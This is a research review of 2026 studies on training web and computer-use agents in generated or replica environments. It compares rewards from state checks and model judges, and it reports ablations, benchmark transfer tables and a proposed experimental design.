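A replica website can look convincing even when its tasks can't be completed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites for shopping, banking, healthcare and three other fields. Before any repairs, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. One shop had a button that seemed to add a mouse to the cart but never changed the cart's stored contents, and it had no button to place the order, so an agent training there would fail to buy the mouse whatever it did.

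The system finds and repairs these faults before training. It also attaches a marker to each button that changes stored data. The marker lists the fields that the button may change. When the agent clicks the button, a language model proposes the new values, and a program rejects any that break the marker's rules. After repair, 94.8% of the tasks could be completed.

The reward at each step combines success with progress:

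reward = success + 0.5 × (change in progress) − 0.2 × (rejected update) − 0.01

Progress is the weighted share of intermediate conditions that hold, such as having the right product in the cart. A failed rollout can earn at most 0.5 for progress, while a successful one earns 1 for success alone. The researchers trained with PPO, where such a progress bonus can help, unlike in standard GRPO.

They then removed one component at a time and trained a very small agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on the result. They tested it on synthetic websites that it had not seen:

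| Version | Tasks that could be completed | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Without the feasibility check | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| Without validation of stored changes | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| Without the progress reward | 94.8% | 42.6% |

Removing the feasibility check hurt performance the most. An agent may therefore learn less from broken websites with accurate state checks than from working websites with sparse rewards.

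The gains also reached test suites that the system had not generated:

| Training | WebArena (180 tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired websites, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired websites, with the progress reward | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

WebShop is a simulated shop and MiniWoB++ is a set of small practice pages, so these results show transfer between artificial environments. The gain was smallest on WebArena, which has the most realistic sites of the three.

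Zhang and colleagues also found that their progress score predicted success better than a model judge's estimate of progress. The test favours their score because the same task conditions define both the score and success. They didn't train an agent on the judge's estimates.

### From cloned websites to real ones

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) also tested their agents on live sites. Their system, VeriEnv, gives a coding agent screenshots of a real website, and the agent builds a working copy with its own database. One copy costs about $3.60 and takes 83.5 minutes to build. A language model then writes tasks, each with a program that queries the copy for the correct answer.

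In rejection fine-tuning, the agent attempts the tasks and is then trained to imitate the rollouts that pass the checks. The checks serve as a filter on the training data, so the results don't directly show how well the same checks would work as a reward in reinforcement learning.

The agents trained on copies of 97 websites, none of which appeared in the tests. The Online-Mind2Web test used 220 tasks on real websites, after the researchers removed sites that block agents:

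| Model | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% → 13.9% | 13.2% → 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 12.7% | 11.4% → 24.6% |

On the real websites, this means 16 more tasks for Qwen and 29 more for Llama. These gains are clearer than GUI-Genesis's, although a model judge scored the tasks. Qwen's score on the hardest group of tasks fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Existing demonstrations worked almost as well for Llama on this test, raising its score to 24.1%, but Chae and colleagues suspect that some of them overlap with the test.

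The agents improved even though many of the checks were faulty. Human reviewers judged only 76% of a small sample of checks to be correct. The most common fault occurred when a reset filled the database with different random data, so the expected answer no longer matched the site.

Chae and colleagues also compared VeriEnv with PAE, an earlier method that trains on the original websites with a judge. VeriEnv's agents improved more, but the two methods use different websites, tasks and rewards, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

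### Practice on a whole simulated computer

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of transfer. Its system, WildAWM, invents a person and fills a computer with several days of that person's files, messages and website accounts. Every task requires the agent to use the graphical interface, the command line, and tools called through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software. In one task, the agent must read a chat message, compare product specifications in local files, put the right surge protector in a shopping cart, and message a colleague. Two products have the same specifications, so the agent has to look at their photos.

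The researchers trained two models on 308 tasks. The models first imitated 100 rollouts by a larger model, GLM-5.2, and then practised 208 other tasks with state checks as the reward. They improved on all eight outside test suites:

| Test suite | 4B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.4 → 45.7 | 69.6 → 80.8 |
| WebArena | 30.1 → 39.8 | 53.5 → 67.3 |
| QwenClawBench | 44.1 → 48.4 | 57.9 → 61.4 |
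| ClawEval | 26.7 → 36.7 | 38.0 → 54.7 |
| CUA-Gym | 21.4 → 37.4 | 53.7 → 66.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 18.2 → 22.5 | 33.2 → 49.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 13.2 → 21.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 7.0 → 9.0 | 23.6 → 26.3 |
| Average | 21.8 → 30.0 | 42.8 → 53.4 |

The 35B model gained 13.7 points on WebArena, much more than the 3.7 points that Bowen Wang and colleagues achieved with CUA-Gym on a model of similar size. However, the two projects started from different models, and WildAWM's agents can also use the command line and other tools, so its results measure general computer skill rather than just clicking and typing on the screen.

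Reinforcement learning accounts for roughly half of the 35B model's average gain. Without the demonstrations, it still raised the average from 42.8 to 48.1, but the model switched between interfaces less often than before. The model learned to combine interfaces from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning helped more with long tasks. Raising the step limit from 40 to 120 added 9.7 points for the model trained only on demonstrations and 17.0 points for the one also trained with reinforcement learning.

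The reward is 1 for success, less than 0.1 for a failed rollout that passes some of the checks, and −1 for an invalid action. Removing the partial credit lowered the average score by 2.3 points. Removing the penalty for invalid actions lowered it by 1.2 points, but the effect varied widely across benchmarks. Scores on WebArena and OSWorld-Verified each fell by 8.4 points, while scores on ClawEval and Agents' Last Exam rose.

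Training helped most on tasks of medium difficulty. No version clearly improved on the hardest quarter of the outside tasks, where the model that supplied the demonstrations also did poorly.

The quality of the checks mattered too. WildAWM keeps a task only if the state check and two model judges agree on all six trial rollouts. In a separate experiment, the 4B model learned to imitate demonstrations from tasks chosen either with or without this rule. Its average on three outside suites rose from 29.5 to 35.3 with the rule and fell to 28.8 without it. Its OSWorld-Verified score fell slightly even with the rule.

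### A steep drop on unfamiliar tasks

Other results suggest that some agents' skills are narrow. EvoCUA-8B, an open agent from a project that also generates synthetic environments, scored 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified. When Wei and colleagues tested it on OpenComputer's tasks, it completed 10.9%. They conclude that strong results on existing desktop tests don't necessarily transfer to a wider range of software. Their figures for other models complicate this explanation:

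| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer tasks completed | OpenComputer checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B is a general-purpose model, and its score fell about as far as EvoCUA's. The scoring rule may explain part of the pattern, because an agent completes a task only if it passes all of the roughly seven checks. If the checks were independent, an agent that passed each one 90% of the time would complete 48% of the tasks, and one that passed each 70% of the time would complete 8%. The OSWorld-Verified scores also come from results published by other groups, which may have used different software to run the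 agent.

The drop is a good reason not to treat a score on one suite as a measure of general skill, but it isn't evidence that training on state checks makes agents narrow. Testing that would require running EvoCUA's starting model on both suites to see whether training raised one score without raising the other.

### Changing only the reward

None of these transfer results shows that the agents needed a state check. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, tested this more directly by training the same agents on the same OSWorld tasks with four different rewards, one from OSWorld's own scripts and three from model judges.

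Their judge, SeekJudge, first turns the rollout into a written timeline, then queries one screenshot at a time until it has enough evidence. Wan and colleagues found that judges given many screenshots together became less accurate as more images were added, even when the decisive one was always present. Querying screenshots one at a time avoids this problem. SeekJudge runs on a 9-billion-parameter model trained on about 10,000 rollouts labelled by larger models.

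The experiment covered three areas of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. Each area had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. The researchers trained a separate agent for each area with GRPO and kept everything except the reward the same. The scripts scored all the tests, which should favour the agents trained on scripts if it favours any of them. These are the average success rates on the test tasks:

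| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

SeekJudge averaged 3.3 points higher than the scripts (standard error about 1.15) and led in five of the six combinations of agent and area. The other two judges did slightly worse than the scripts on average, so the quality of the judge mattered more than the choice between a judge and a script.

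The agents trained with scripts as the reward did better on their training tasks than those trained with SeekJudge. Qwen3-VL, for example, succeeded on 56.2% of them with scripts and 48.9% with SeekJudge. With so few training tasks, an agent may learn details that satisfy particular scripts but don't help with new tasks.

The main comparison also changes more than the source of the reward. The scripts' reward was pass or fail, while SeekJudge gave a graded score and added credit for good steps. Wan and colleagues removed this difference in one case, UI-TARS on Impress:

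| Reward | Form | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | Pass or fail | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge | Pass or fail | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge | Graded | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge | Graded, with credit for steps | 30.1% | 38.8% |

When both sources gave pass-or-fail rewards, SeekJudge still led by 5.5 points. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the source of the reward. But it covers only one agent and one application, and scores varied by about two points between repeated runs.

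The test scores are averages of tests run every 15 steps throughout training, so they favour rewards that improve the agent quickly and may not show which reward produces the best final agent. The standard error reflects variation between runs but not the choice of tasks, and another dozen tasks per area could change the ranking.

In three other experiments, state checks did slightly better than judges in otherwise similar training, by 0.7 points in GUI-Genesis, 0.9 in the Interactive Reward Agent experiment and 2.6 in GSAR's phone tasks. None of these margins is large enough to rank the two reward sources reliably. Together with SeekJudge's results, these experiments suggest that a good judge can train a small agent about as well as a script can. The practical reason to use a state check is then that it takes few resources to run and is easy to inspect. Even after Wan and colleagues made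 SeekJudge faster, each 48.8-second round of interaction included 7.9 seconds of overhead, most of it spent waiting for SeekJudge's verdicts.

### The comparison with format and action rewards

These experiments leave out the rewards for correct format and matching actions. WildAWM shows the effect of removing a format penalty from a state-based reward, but not what an agent learns from a format reward alone. Wan and colleagues mention one related experiment, PRO-CUA, which had no state check. In it, a reward for the quality of each step outperformed a reward for matching recorded actions.

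A direct comparison would take one agent that had already learned the required format through imitation and train a separate copy with each of four rewards: format only, matching actions, a state check and a model judge. All copies would train on the same replica tasks, each with a recorded solution and a tested state check. The state check and the judge should both return pass or fail at first, and a second round could add partial credit to both. Because action matching needs no running software, researchers should compare the rewards at equal amounts of computation as well as at equal numbers of examples.

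The final test should use unfamiliar applications, including real ones where the researchers have test accounts. People who don't know which reward each agent received should score the results and record any side effects.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If scores vary by two points between runs, as Wan and colleagues found, detecting a three-point difference with 80% probability takes about seven training runs per reward. For success rates near 40%, it also takes about 4,200 test tasks per reward, or fewer if the researchers compare the agents task by task.
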